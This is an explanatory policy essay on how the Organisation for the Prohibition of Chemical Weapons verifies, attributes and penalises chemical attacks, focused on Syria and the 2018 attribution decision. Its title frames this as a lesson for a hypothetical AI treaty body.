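# How the chemical weapons treaty body names and penalises violators, and whether an AI treaty body could do the same

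## What the Convention lets its organisation do about a violation

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty, in force since 1997, that bans states from developing, making, holding or using chemical weapons. It also obliges them to destroy any stocks and production plants they have, under international inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the treaty. It has 193 member states, nearly every country in the world.

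For its first fifteen years or so, the OPCW mostly dealt with members that had fallen behind on their duties, for example by destroying their chemical weapons late. Since 2014 it has also dealt with members accused of using such weapons. Once inspectors have found a violation, can the OPCW itself penalise the violator, or can only governments do that? A body verifying and enforcing an agreement to limit AI development would face the same question, and the OPCW's experience offers some evidence on it.

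Penalising a violator takes three steps. The first is to establish that an attack involved a chemical weapon. The second is to name the user, which diplomats call attribution. The third is to impose a penalty, meaning any loss the violator suffers because of the violation, from a lost vote to economic sanctions. Completing one step doesn't guarantee the next. Chemists can find sarin, a nerve agent, in a soil sample without knowing who dropped the bomb, and a government named in an official report may face no penalty.

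### The three organs and their votes

*Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW three organs. The Conference of the States Parties (the Conference) includes all members, each with one vote, and normally meets once a year. The Conference elects the 41 members of the Executive Council (the Council) for two-year terms. Nine come from Africa, nine from Asia, five from Eastern Europe, seven from Latin America and the Caribbean, and ten from Western Europe and associated states. The remaining seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. The Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat) consists of inspectors and other staff under a Director-General, and none of them may take instructions from a government.

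The Secretariat supplies facts, and the two political organs decide what to do about them. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calls the text "relatively vague" about who decides that a state has broken the treaty. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators and then worked at the Secretariat for 13 years, says some negotiators insisted that each government would judge for itself, while others expected the Council to judge for everyone. He infers that the Council has the power to decide, partly because it can act by majority vote and partly because the treaty explicitly requires it to consider, after a challenge inspection, whether a breach has occurred. A challenge inspection is one that a member demands on another member's territory and that the other may not refuse.

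On matters of substance, the Conference first tries for consensus. If that fails, the chairman puts off the vote for 24 hours and tries again, after which a two-thirds majority of members "present and voting" is enough. The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, whether or not they turn up. It has 41 members, so a decision on substance takes 28 votes, and 14 members can block one just by abstaining or staying away.

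The Conference leaves abstentions out of the count, whereas in the Council an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In June 2018, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat name perpetrators in Syria. Those 82 states were fewer than half the membership but cast 77 per cent of the votes, so the decision passed. FDD (2021), a memo from an advocacy think tank in Washington, classed 38 member states as frequent abstainers and another 27 as tending to vote with Russia. The memo used these categories to lobby the United States to win over the abstainers.

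No member has a veto in either organ. The Council can vote on matters of substance without first trying for consensus. According to a legal commentary cited by Trapp, this is because suspected violations call for prompt decisions, which a consensus rule would make easy to block. In practice, the Council has generally been guided by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page. Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, think this habit helps build broad support as the treaty regime evolves but is unsuited to cases that need firm and swift action.

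### The measures in Article XII

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains the measures against a violator, but it does not set a penalty for each offence as a criminal code would. Trapp and Tang explain that the political organs have to weigh each case, considering how willing the state is to correct the situation and how much a failure to correct it would damage the norm.

At the mildest level, the Council consults the state concerned and can ask it to fix the problem by a deadline. Much of the OPCW's compliance work has stayed at about this level or below it. When some states were going to miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles, the Conference set out the steps they had to take and the progress reports they had to submit, but avoided calling them "non-compliant".

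If a state lets the Council's deadline pass, the Conference may restrict or suspend its "rights and privileges" under the Convention until the state does what the treaty requires. The article doesn't list these rights, so the Conference can choose which to take away. In 2021 it took away Syria's vote, among other rights. A suspended state remains a party to the treaty with all its obligations. On a plain reading, the Conference acts on the Council's recommendation. The Council's request to the state and its recommendation to the Conference each need 28 votes, so fourteen Council members can stop a suspension before it reaches the Conference.

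If prohibited activities could seriously damage the object and purpose of the Convention, the Conference can go further and recommend "collective measures" to member states, in conformity with international law. The article does not specify the measures. Economic sanctions would be an obvious choice, but Trapp notes that the use of force remains with the UN Security Council under the UN Charter. Because the Conference can only recommend measures, each government decides for itself whether to adopt them.

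The strongest measure is referral to the UN. In cases of particular gravity, the Conference must bring the issue to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, and the Executive Council must do so directly if the case is also urgent. Trapp and Tang describe this as a gateway to the wider UN system, since the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every state. However, any of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution.

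So only one of the four measures, the suspension of rights, is a penalty the OPCW can impose on its own. A request does nothing to the violator beyond embarrassing it, and the two more serious measures pass the matter to governments, acting individually or together at the UN.

Neither article provides for fines. The words "inter alia" in the paragraph on suspension arguably leave room for penalties that the drafters did not list, but the OPCW would still have no means of collecting money from a state that refused to pay. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention expressly rules out expulsion by providing that no state party "shall be deprived of its membership". There is a reasonable case for this rule, because a state outside the organisation might consider itself free of inspections, and the other members would especially want inspections in a country that had just used nerve gas.

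The Convention's one nearly automatic penalty is for debt. A member whose unpaid dues equal or exceed its contributions for the preceding two full years loses its vote, unless the Conference is satisfied that the member couldn't pay for reasons beyond its control. Nobody has to propose the penalty or gather a majority for it. A member that uses chemical weapons, by contrast, keeps its vote until the Council has made a request, the member has missed the deadline, the Council has recommended suspension, and two-thirds of the votes in the Conference have supported it.

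### Why the organisation at first named nobody

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, during a civil war, and reports of new chemical attacks there began early in 2014. Under the treaty, any member could have asked the Council for a formal clarification or demanded a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council (31 members) vote to stop it. No member did either, and as of 2021, according to Trapp and Tang, no state had ever used these procedures against another. They suggest that the political threshold was too high, because both procedures begin with an open accusation and carry an implied link to sanctions.

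The negotiators had not foreseen a state joining during a civil war, Hart adds in *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. They had assumed that a government controls its territory and can let inspectors into it, but much of Syria was outside the government's control.

The Director-General therefore used his general authority to negotiate a Fact-Finding Mission with the Syrian government in 2014, which the Council later endorsed. The team had a mandate to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, but not to determine who. This limit was probably one of the conditions for getting inspectors in at all, since a government under suspicion was unlikely to agree to a mission with the power to accuse it. Individual governments drew their own conclusions about the culprit from the team's reports,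 but the OPCW could not use them to issue a collective finding.

The Fact-Finding Mission's work on the town of Khan Shaykhun shows how narrow its mandate was. An attack there on 4 April 2017 killed at least 86 people. According to Hart, the Mission concluded that they had died from sarin or a similar substance, and that the chemical had come from a single crater made by an aerial bomb or an air-launched rocket. Its mandate did not allow it to address whose aircraft had delivered the weapon.

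### The Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015 to 2017

The Security Council had filled the gap for a time. In August 2015 it voted unanimously, with Russia's support, to set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a body run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria "to the greatest extent feasible". The Mechanism could investigate only incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had already found that chemical weapons were used or likely used. Separate teams therefore handled the questions of whether chemical weapons had been used and who had used them.

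The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) explains that the Mechanism had no judicial powers and could not compel anyone to hand over documents, so it relied on witnesses and governments to cooperate. For each incident, the investigators drew up possible scenarios, including those that member states had put forward, and tested them against the evidence. For Khan Shaykhun and an earlier attack at the village of Umm Hawsh, they interviewed more than 30 victims and witnesses and obtained forensic analysis of more than 250 videos and photographs. A three-member panel then made the findings, requiring independent corroboration for each significant element.

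The case of Umm Hawsh shows how the panel reasoned. Mortar shells containing sulphur mustard, a blistering agent, hit the village in September 2016. Experts put the shells' range at 1 to 2 km and concluded that they had probably come from the east or south-east. The armed group Islamic State had positions east of the village at the time, and the panel held it responsible.

Hart lists the six attacks that the Mechanism attributed. It blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks at Talmenes in April 2014 and at Qmenas and Sarmin in March 2015, and for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. It blamed a non-state actor for sulphur mustard attacks at Marea in August 2015 and at Umm Hawsh.

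The UN did not penalise Syria after the Mechanism named it. On 28 February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have imposed sanctions on Syria based on the Mechanism's earlier findings. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, more than six months before the Mechanism reported on the attack.

The Mechanism's mandate was due to end in November 2017, and Russia vetoed its renewal three times. The first veto came on 24 October, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun was due. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that members should read the report before extending the Mechanism's mandate, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. On 16 November Russia vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate by a year. A rival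 Russian draft, which expressed regret at the lack of site visits and of a full chain of custody for the evidence, won only 4 votes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*. On 17 November Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the mandate by 30 days.

Russia's complaint about method had some merit. The investigators never visited Khan Shaykhun or Umm Hawsh, and the panel conceded that visits would have been valuable. It said that Khan Shaykhun was too dangerous, that someone had disturbed the crater and filled it with concrete, and that it had enough other evidence to reach a conclusion. China and Egypt also wanted better methods. But the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017) shows that the Japanese draft would have had the UN Secretary-General submit proposals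 on the Mechanism's structure and methodology within 20 days. Nebenzia said that he could not support a short technical extension and that "fundamental flaws" had to be corrected before any renewal. A state concerned only with method would probably have accepted a month to fix it. The British explanation, that Russia would not accept any investigation that blamed its Syrian ally, fits the last veto better.

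The three drafts won 11, 11 and 12 of the Security Council's 15 votes. Each had the support of more than two-thirds of all members, so each would have passed under the stricter of the OPCW's two voting rules. The Mechanism ended because its mandate depended on a body where a single state could veto a decision.

The Fact-Finding Mission continued its work, and on 13 June 2018 it reported that sarin and chlorine had very likely been used as weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. By then no international body had the task of finding out who had used them. Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, reports that Ahmet Üzümcü, then Director-General, called this a "major gap". Two weeks after the Mission's report, the members of the OPCW voted to give the organisation that task.

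## The case for letting the organisation name perpetrators

The June 2018 decision began as a British draft with 30 co-sponsors, including the United States, France, Germany, Japan and Turkey. Supporters argued that attackers had little to fear if nobody officially named them.

Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü made this case when he opened the session, warning that if users escaped accountability, nothing would deter the return of chemicals as weapons of war and terror, according to *Chemical weapons*, McLeish's chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. A week earlier, 21 human rights and humanitarian groups had cited unattributed attacks in Syria, Britain and Malaysia as proof that someone had to assign responsibility, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR, 2018). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade of New Zealand, a co-sponsor, wanted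 accountability for any violation and said that the OPCW had to keep evolving to deal with new problems.

The end of the Joint Investigative Mechanism also supports letting the OPCW name perpetrators. Russia used its Security Council veto to stop the Mechanism's investigation of Syria, which no single member could have done in the OPCW's Conference. The Conference alluded to this only mildly in the preamble to its decision, "regretting" that the Mechanism's mandate had lapsed. Later in 2018, Britain denied that supporting attribution by the OPCW meant "choosing sides in big power politics" and said the aim was to restore the taboo against chemical weapons.

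An attacker can sometimes be punished before any official finding names it, as Syria was when the United States launched a missile strike in response to Khan Shaykhun. But a government that distrusts American or British intelligence needs another basis for deciding whom to blame, and so does an organisation that wants to suspend a member's rights. An official finding can provide that basis, though it doesn't guarantee a penalty.

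The OPCW's decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), illustrates the supporters' complaint. In it, the Conference condemned chemical attacks in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and the United Kingdom. It named the Syrian government and Islamic State for attacks the Mechanism had attributed to them, and Islamic State also for attacks Iraq had attributed to it. It named nobody for the nerve agent attacks in Kuala Lumpur in 2017 and Salisbury in 2018, although Britain had already blamed Russia for Salisbury.

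### What the Conference ordered for Syria and for everywhere else

In paragraph 10, the Conference ordered the Secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The order covers every attack there in which the Fact-Finding Mission has found, or later finds, that chemical weapons were used or likely used, except those on which the Mechanism had already reported. An investigation requires neither a request nor Syria's consent. The Secretariat must report regularly to the Council and to the UN Secretary-General. The order has no end date, so opponents cannot stop it by refusing to renew it.

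The Secretariat is to identify perpetrators by reporting all information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. This wording echoes an annex to the Convention, which already requires inspectors who investigate an alleged attack to report anything that might help to identify the weapon's origin. The drafters could therefore present attribution as an extension of an existing legal duty. They also relied on the Conference's general power to oversee the treaty and make decisions on any matter within its scope. Russia and others replied that only the Security Council could assign blame, or that the members would first have to amend the treaty.

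In paragraph 12, the Conference told the Secretariat to preserve its information and pass it to UN investigators. The main recipient is the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, which the UN General Assembly created in 2016 to prepare case files on crimes in Syria for national and international courts. Evidence can therefore reach a prosecutor even if the OPCW's members never agree on a penalty.

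The provisions for the rest of the world are much weaker. In paragraph 19, the Conference affirmed that whenever someone uses chemical weapons on a member's territory, those responsible "should be identified". It praised the value of an independent investigation by the Secretariat but did not order one. Paragraph 20 allows the Director-General to provide "technical expertise" for identifying perpetrators if a member asks for it while investigating a possible attack on its own territory.

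Paragraph 20 uses "can" where the Syrian mandate uses "shall". The affected state investigates with the OPCW's help, and nobody else can start the process. This suits a country attacked from outside, such as Ukraine, which accuses Russia of using chemicals on the battlefield. But a government that has gassed its own citizens is unlikely to ask for help identifying the perpetrators. If only paragraph 20 had applied to Syria in 2018, its government could have prevented any attribution by not requesting help.

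The decision gave the OPCW a strong power over Syria but only a modest advisory role elsewhere. This was probably necessary to win a majority, although it let critics accuse the Conference of singling Syria out.

### How 82 votes became a two-thirds majority

Representatives of 152 states attended the session. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists 82 states that voted for the draft and 24 that voted against, and McLeish adds that 26 abstained. Abstentions didn't count towards the total, so the draft needed two-thirds of 106 votes, or 71, and passed with 11 to spare.

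The draft passed because abstentions did not count towards the total. If the 26 abstentions had counted, the total would have been 132 and the draft would have needed 88 votes. Under the Council's stricter rule, it would have needed 129. If 18 of the abstaining states had voted against the draft, it would also have failed, with the share in favour just below two-thirds.

The opposition extended well beyond Syria's close allies. Only nine states had voted against the agenda earlier in the session, but 24 voted against the final decision, including India, South Africa, the Philippines, Botswana and Uganda. India had also voted against an unsuccessful amendment from Kazakhstan. Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi proposed amendments too, and none of the five won more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew a rival draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the British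 text passed.

The opponents then contested the funding. The draft budget for 2019 included money for carrying out the decision, and in October 2018 the Council voted 27 to 5 for it, with 8 abstentions, one vote short of the 28 it needed. In November the Conference passed the budget by 99 votes to 27. It also rejected, by 82 votes to 30, a proposal from China and Russia to have a working group review the plans for implementing the decision. The new power did not have to be renewed, but it still depended on a majority voting to fund it.

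### How the team chooses and judges its cases

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019 as part of the Secretariat. Its coordinator described it as small when presenting its first findings (OPCW, 2020). The team continued the work of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, but under the OPCW's sole authority, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*. Like the Mechanism, it cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents.

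By then the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use of chemical weapons in 39 incidents. The team's first report, OPCW (2020), describes how the team narrowed these down. The team removed the six that the Mechanism had attributed, then ranked the other 33 by number of casualties, quality of existing evidence and type of chemical. It also considered whether an incident fitted a pattern and how hard it would be to find more information. This produced a provisional list of nine, and the team began with three of these, all attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

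The team has named a perpetrator in every report it has published so far. But it favoured incidents with good evidence, which makes sense for a small team, so one can't infer that it would have succeeded with the other two dozen incidents.

For each finding, the team requires "reasonable grounds to believe" that a person or group was involved. This means a sufficient and reliable body of information, consistent with other information, that would lead "an ordinarily prudent person" to that belief. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use the same standard. The International Criminal Court's statute uses the same phrase for issuing an arrest warrant, but requires a considerably higher standard of proof for a conviction. The standard therefore suits a body whose findings are supposed to start further proceedings.

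The team only establishes facts. The Council and the Conference decide whether those facts mean a state has broken the Convention, and courts decide whether any individual is guilty. For the team, a "perpetrator" can be a person, an armed group or a government that carried out, organised or sponsored an attack.

A Security Council resolution required Syria to give the OPCW immediate access to sites and people. Syria still refused to recognise the team or let it in, so the team worked from outside the country. It interviewed 20 people, received information from 16 member states and obtained satellite images, videos, flight data and laboratory analyses. It decided not to treat Syria's refusal as evidence of guilt.

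### The three attacks on Ltamenah

In March 2017, the opposition controlled Ltamenah, about 24 km north-west of the government-held city of Hama. Armed groups advanced to within 5 km of Hama. A Syrian airbase lay close to the front, so the government had a military motive for stopping them. The opposition also had a possible motive to fake a gas attack, which could have discredited the government.

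The team therefore tested several scenarios for each attack. The weapon could have come from an aircraft, been launched from the ground, or been carried to the site. There might also have been no chemical attack, only an ordinary explosion at a spot that someone later contaminated.

For the sarin attacks of 24 and 30 March, the best evidence came from pieces of the bombs. Syria had built an aerial bomb, the M4000, that carried the ingredients of sarin in two compartments. The front compartment held a compound called DF, and the rear held isopropanol, an alcohol, mixed with hexamine. Before crews loaded the bomb onto an aircraft, a paddle pierced the membrane between the compartments and stirred the contents. This design left distinctive parts that investigators could look for.

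A heavy cone-shaped fragment from the crater of 24 March matched the nose of an M4000. At the site of the second sarin attack, on 30 March, people had collected two filling plugs and part of a mixing paddle. Both plugs were intact, and specialists struggled to open them. Laboratories found chemicals linked to sarin inside all three objects, and the paddle mechanism still contained grease. For someone staging an attack, getting sarin inside closed plugs would have been far harder than splashing it on scrap metal.

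The chemical evidence also pointed to Syria. Three laboratories analysed five samples of DF from the Syrian stockpile, and one laboratory made sarin from two of them and, for comparison, from its own DF. The by-products strongly correlated with the chemicals found at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. As far as the investigators could establish, nobody outside the Syrian authorities had made sarin of this type.

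Flight data and local aircraft spotters placed a Syrian Su-22 jet over the area on both mornings. Only the Syrian air force flew the Su-22 in that part of the war. Patients had pinpoint pupils, shortness of breath and other symptoms consistent with nerve agent poisoning.

The team then considered explanations that would clear the Syrian government. Syria itself insisted that it had never lost control of its stockpile, which counted against the theory that rebels had captured its bombs or chemicals. The team also considered whether an armed group had staged the attack with contaminated fragments from an old test range. It learned that Syria had tested the M4000 with sulphur mustard, not sarin, so such fragments would have carried the wrong chemical. People who had staged an attack would presumably also have publicised it, but the attack of 24 March received almost no attention, and the Fact-Finding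 Mission first heard of it while investigating Khan Shaykhun.

The attack of 25 March was harder to trace. A gas cylinder crashed through the roof of a hospital built into a cave and released chlorine. Chlorine has many industrial uses and no comparable feature linking it to Syria. The team could not retrieve the cylinder, and a medical expert who reviewed the patients' records would not conclude with high confidence that chlorine had caused their symptoms.

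Here the case rested mainly on how the cylinder had arrived. Witnesses saw a helicopter drop it, and the spotters had reported two helicopters leaving the Hama airbase 15 to 20 minutes before. A forensic institute estimated from images that the cylinder was about 38 cm wide and the hole in the roof at least 50 cm. Marks on the cylinder fitted the kind of steel frame used for dropping such weapons from helicopters. The government's opponents had no aircraft in the area, so the investigators could identify the only party able to deliver the cylinder from the air, even without tracing the chemical to its maker.

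The team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out all three attacks. The attacks affected at least 16 people on 24 March, at least 30 on 25 March and at least 60 on 30 March. Up to three people died in the attack on the hospital, including a surgeon who was operating when the gas came in.

The findings have weak points. The Fact-Finding Mission did not receive the nose fragment until February 2018, almost 11 months after the attack. The team reconstructed the fragment's movements from videos and interviews, which is less secure than having an inspector collect it from the crater. However, the team set aside another fragment because it could neither settle where that fragment came from nor fully confirm who had handled it. The detailed sarin analysis is also confidential, so member states can read it but outside scientists can't check it.

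The team also could not say who had given the orders. It reasoned that attacks of such strategic importance required orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it lacked the evidence to reconstruct the chain of command. The public version of its report omits commanders' names, which member states can see in a confidential annex.

When the report came out in April 2020, Fernando Arias, Üzümcü's successor, said any further action was up to the organisation, the UN Secretary-General and the international community, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The Secretary-General forwarded the report to the Security Council a week later, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 April 2020 from the Secretary-General* (2020). The report led the OPCW to suspend Syria's voting rights a year later.

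### The later reports

By January 2026 the team had published four more reports, each on a single attack.

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Casualties | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | 12 named people affected | Syrian air force |
| Third, January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | 43 named people killed, dozens more affected | Syrian air force |
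| Fourth, February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | 11 named people affected | Islamic State |
| Fifth, January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | 35 named people injured, dozens more affected | Syrian air force |

Counting Ltamenah, the five reports cover seven attacks. The team blamed the Syrian government's forces for six and Islamic State for one, at Marea. The Marea finding counts against the charge that the team existed only to accuse the government, although the team's mandate still applied to Syria alone. The team has now named a perpetrator for six of the nine attacks on its provisional list. The other three, at Al-Tamanah and Kafr Zeita, date from April 2014.

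The fifth report was the first the team prepared with Syria's cooperation. President Bashar al-Assad fled the country on 8 December 2024, and the new authorities gave investigators full access to the country and to official documents (OPCW, 2026). The team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. It concluded that a helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit, had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near a hospital.

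This time the team also had the weapon, which the OPCW had stored since April 2017. Specialists could look for traces of chlorine in its rust, paint and brass valve, which had not been possible with the cylinder from the Ltamenah hospital. Its markings were less certain evidence of its history. In a March 2026 correction, OPCW (2026) noted beside the list of markings that industrial gas cylinders are intended for multiple uses.

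Access clearly helped, but the team had already named perpetrators in four reports without it. A government can make attribution slower and less certain by refusing entry, but it cannot necessarily prevent it. The delay alone may be enough to protect the government from consequences. The Fact-Finding Mission concluded only in January 2022 that someone had used a chlorine cylinder as a weapon at Kafr Zeita in October 2016 (OPCW, 2022). The team named the user four years after that, when the government responsible had been out of power for more than a year.

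## The case that only the Security Council may assign blame

Russia has never accepted that the OPCW may name perpetrators. In October 2025, its envoy Vladimir Tarabrin repeated Russia's position that attribution contradicts the Convention and encroaches on the UN Security Council's exclusive rights, according to TASS's *OPCW's new 'blame office' undermines organization's credibility*. Iran argued in 2018 that the new task of attribution was neither useful nor necessary, and India objected to it on legal grounds.

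The opponents make four separate complaints: the treaty does not allow attribution, blame is the Security Council's business, voting on such matters splits the organisation, and the investigators are not impartial. Someone could accept one and reject the rest, since an investigation can, for example, be lawful and still biased.

### Whether the treaty allows it

Two days after the vote, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) argued from the treaty's text that the Conference, the Council and the Secretariat have no mandate to attribute violations, and that members would have to amend the Convention under Article XV to give them one. The argument rests on the principle that a treaty binds states only to what they agreed to when they signed it, so a majority cannot add new commitments later.

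India reached the same conclusion, though it was less hostile to begin with. *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (Embassy of India in the Netherlands, 2018) said that perpetrators must be held accountable, but called the new powers "tantamount to an amendment". India objected that the Director-General, a single official, would gain "unprecedented and unchecked powers" that governments could exploit for partisan ends, and that the investigator would also act as judge. It was still willing to discuss timely attribution if this stayed strictly within the Convention.

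Under Article XV, an amendment fails if a single member votes against it at the conference called to consider it. If an amendment had been required, Syria could therefore have blocked the investigation of its own air force.

Alexander Orakhelashvili, an international lawyer at the University of Birmingham, gives the fullest legal version of the objection in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (2020). He begins with the International Court of Justice, which has held that a correctly conducted vote does not make a decision lawful if the organisation lacked the power to take it. In an earlier opinion, on the costs of UN peacekeeping, the Court allowed UN organs to do things the UN Charter doesn't mention, as long as the Charter authorises that kind of activity.

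Orakhelashvili thinks attribution fails this test. He argues that OPCW inspectors verify what a state possesses, whereas attribution concerns what a state did in a particular conflict. He adds that the Secretariat has only supporting tasks and must take unresolved doubts about compliance to the Executive Council. The Conference could arguably have created its own investigative body, but in his view it could not give the Secretariat that task.

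The treaty's text supports Orakhelashvili less than this suggests. The drafters relied on general powers in Article VIII, paragraphs 19 and 20, which also instruct the Conference to review compliance and to promote the treaty's object and purpose. Under paragraph 37, which he himself quotes, the Secretariat also carries out functions "delegated to it by the Conference and the Executive Council".

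His distinction between possession and use is also hard to reconcile with the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on verification. One part of the annex, *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, deals with chemical attacks. Inspectors may enter hospitals and refugee camps, interview eyewitnesses and attend autopsies. The 2018 decision echoes this part's duty to report on a weapon's origin.

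Still, knowing where a weapon came from does not by itself establish who fired it. Investigations under the annex also begin with a member's request, while the Investigation and Identification Team needs none. Supporters have to rely on the broad wording of Article VIII to cover these differences.

India complains that the investigator acts as judge. Trapp's formal answer is that the political organs do the judging, not the team. The distinction is real but slight, since there is little left to judge once the team has found that a government's air force dropped sarin. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused* described the team's first report as the first time the Secretariat had formally charged a member with breaking the ban on use.

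Orakhelashvili also asks what would happen if the team made a mistake. The Conference would need a two-thirds majority to reject a finding, and he sees no safeguard in the 2018 decision if most members doubted the evidence but fell short of that majority. This problem would remain even if the decision were lawful.

Others read the treaty as more permissive. Sossai (2019), in *Identifying the Perpetrators of Chemical Attacks in Syria*, examines the legal basis for reading the existing Convention as allowing the OPCW to identify perpetrators. A month before the vote, Üzümcü told an audience in London that there was "nothing in the Convention that precludes such a role". Trapp regards the attribution decisions as legally binding but acknowledges that some members consider them an amendment in disguise.

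No international court appears to have ruled on the question. A majority of members have treated the decision as valid by voting to fund it, but Orakhelashvili replies that practice doesn't create legality. He concludes that members need not cooperate with the team or accept its findings, and that its costs are not valid expenses of the organisation. A member that refuses to pay these costs risks losing its vote, which happens if it withholds enough of its dues. The supporters have the stronger argument on the text, but the dispute is settled only in practice.

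### Whether blame belongs to the Security Council

Russia's other legal argument, made by its Foreign Ministry, is that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is a major part of that power. Two weeks before the vote, Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, had said that only an agreement within the Security Council could legitimately re-establish an attribution mechanism, Sanders-Zakre reports. Ecuador likewise reminded the Conference that the Security Council has the principal responsibility for international peace and security.

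A serious concern behind this position, which the Russian statement does not spell out, is that a government could use an official finding of guilt to justify an attack the Security Council has not authorised. Meier (2018), in *Chemical Weapons Attacks*, points out that the United States struck Syria in April 2017, and again with Britain and France in April 2018, before any international investigation had named a culprit for the chemical attacks that prompted the strikes. He thought this might change once the OPCW could name culprits, and that Germany could then come under pressure to join in. A state worried about such strikes would have reason to leave attribution to the Security Council, which also authorises force.

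But naming a perpetrator is not itself coercion. Even Orakhelashvili concedes that a mechanism to establish liability is not an enforcement action and so does not inherently fall within the Security Council's monopoly. The UN has not reserved this task for the Security Council either. The Human Rights Council, a separate UN body, has investigated abuses in Syria since 2011 and repeatedly published reports on chemical attacks there.

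The 2018 decision also left the Security Council's powers intact. Russia can still veto any resolution there that relies on the team's findings, but it can no longer prevent their publication.

Orakhelashvili's remaining objection is practical. The Security Council could order Syria to admit the Joint Investigative Mechanism, whereas no organ of the OPCW can force a member to open its territory to the team. He predicted that the arrangements would therefore be inefficient. Working from outside Syria, the team has since named perpetrators, though slowly. The Mechanism never visited Khan Shaykhun, even though it had Security Council orders to support it.

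Russia was willing to accept some form of international attribution. Meier records that in 2018 it proposed a new UN investigative mechanism to take over the work of the Fact-Finding Mission and the Joint Investigative Mechanism, but could not gather enough support. Western governments had also declined to back Russian proposals for a body with a mandate beyond Syria, which would have addressed the complaint that investigators were singling out one country.

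Any such body would have been as vulnerable to Russia's veto as the Joint Investigative Mechanism was. Simon Adams, who headed the campaign group Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, stressed the threat of that veto before the June session in a statement published by the human rights federation FIDH. If only the Security Council may assign blame, its five permanent members can stop it from blaming them or any state they choose to protect.

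### Decisions by vote and the failed Review Conference

The June 2018 vote broke the OPCW's habit of deciding by consensus. According to Meier, the members had never before made such a radical change to the organisation's procedures by majority vote.

The Conference also acted quickly. Britain and ten other states asked for the special session on 29 May. Britain sent out a first draft on 13 June and a revised one on 22 June, and the Conference adopted it five days later. India had spoken to the drafters but said that the consultations remained incomplete. According to SIPRI's *Strengthening Global Regimes* (2020), some members wanted to wait for the regular meetings in November, which would have allowed more time to build consensus. The states requesting the session replied that chemical attacks posed an "unprecedented threat" to the treaty.

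Ecuador argued that any decision that might amount to an amendment needed consensus to be legitimate. Russia pointed out that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision. That figure is correct but misleading, because only 24 of the 111 voted against, while 61 neither voted nor abstained, including 41 that did not attend the session. Still, the 24 included seven African and three Latin American states and none from Western Europe or North America, so the division was partly regional.

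The argument for consensus is weakened by how poorly it has served the OPCW in hard cases. Trapp describes how, during the organisation's first fifteen years, the Council delayed or avoided decisions whenever its members could not agree, a habit one observer called a "culture of deferral". Delay may be tolerable when a state is late with a declaration, but when a state has used nerve gas, consensus requires the agreement of the accused.

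Voting also had drawbacks, some of which appeared in November 2018. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) describes an unusually contentious annual session, which the members had to suspend because they could not agree on a report of the proceedings. China complained that the budget, which included money for attribution, should have passed by consensus instead of being "forced to a vote". Pakistan blamed the attribution mechanism for hampering the spirit of cooperation.

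The Fourth Review Conference followed from 21 to 30 November. Members hold these meetings every five years to assess how the treaty is working and set its direction. This time they did not agree on a final document. They disagreed about chemical weapons use in Syria, the Joint Investigative Mechanism and attribution. Trapp also lists the gaps in Syria's declaration of its weapons and the poisoning in Salisbury. The chairman, from El Salvador, issued a report under his own name. His first version indicated where members disagreed, but he replaced it the same day with one that did not.

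The British delegate blamed the lack of agreement on "a very small minority" of states that had used chemical weapons or defended their use, while Russia accused the West of breaking consensus. France and 65 other countries, about a third of the membership, issued a joint declaration rejecting chemical weapons and calling for stronger verification.

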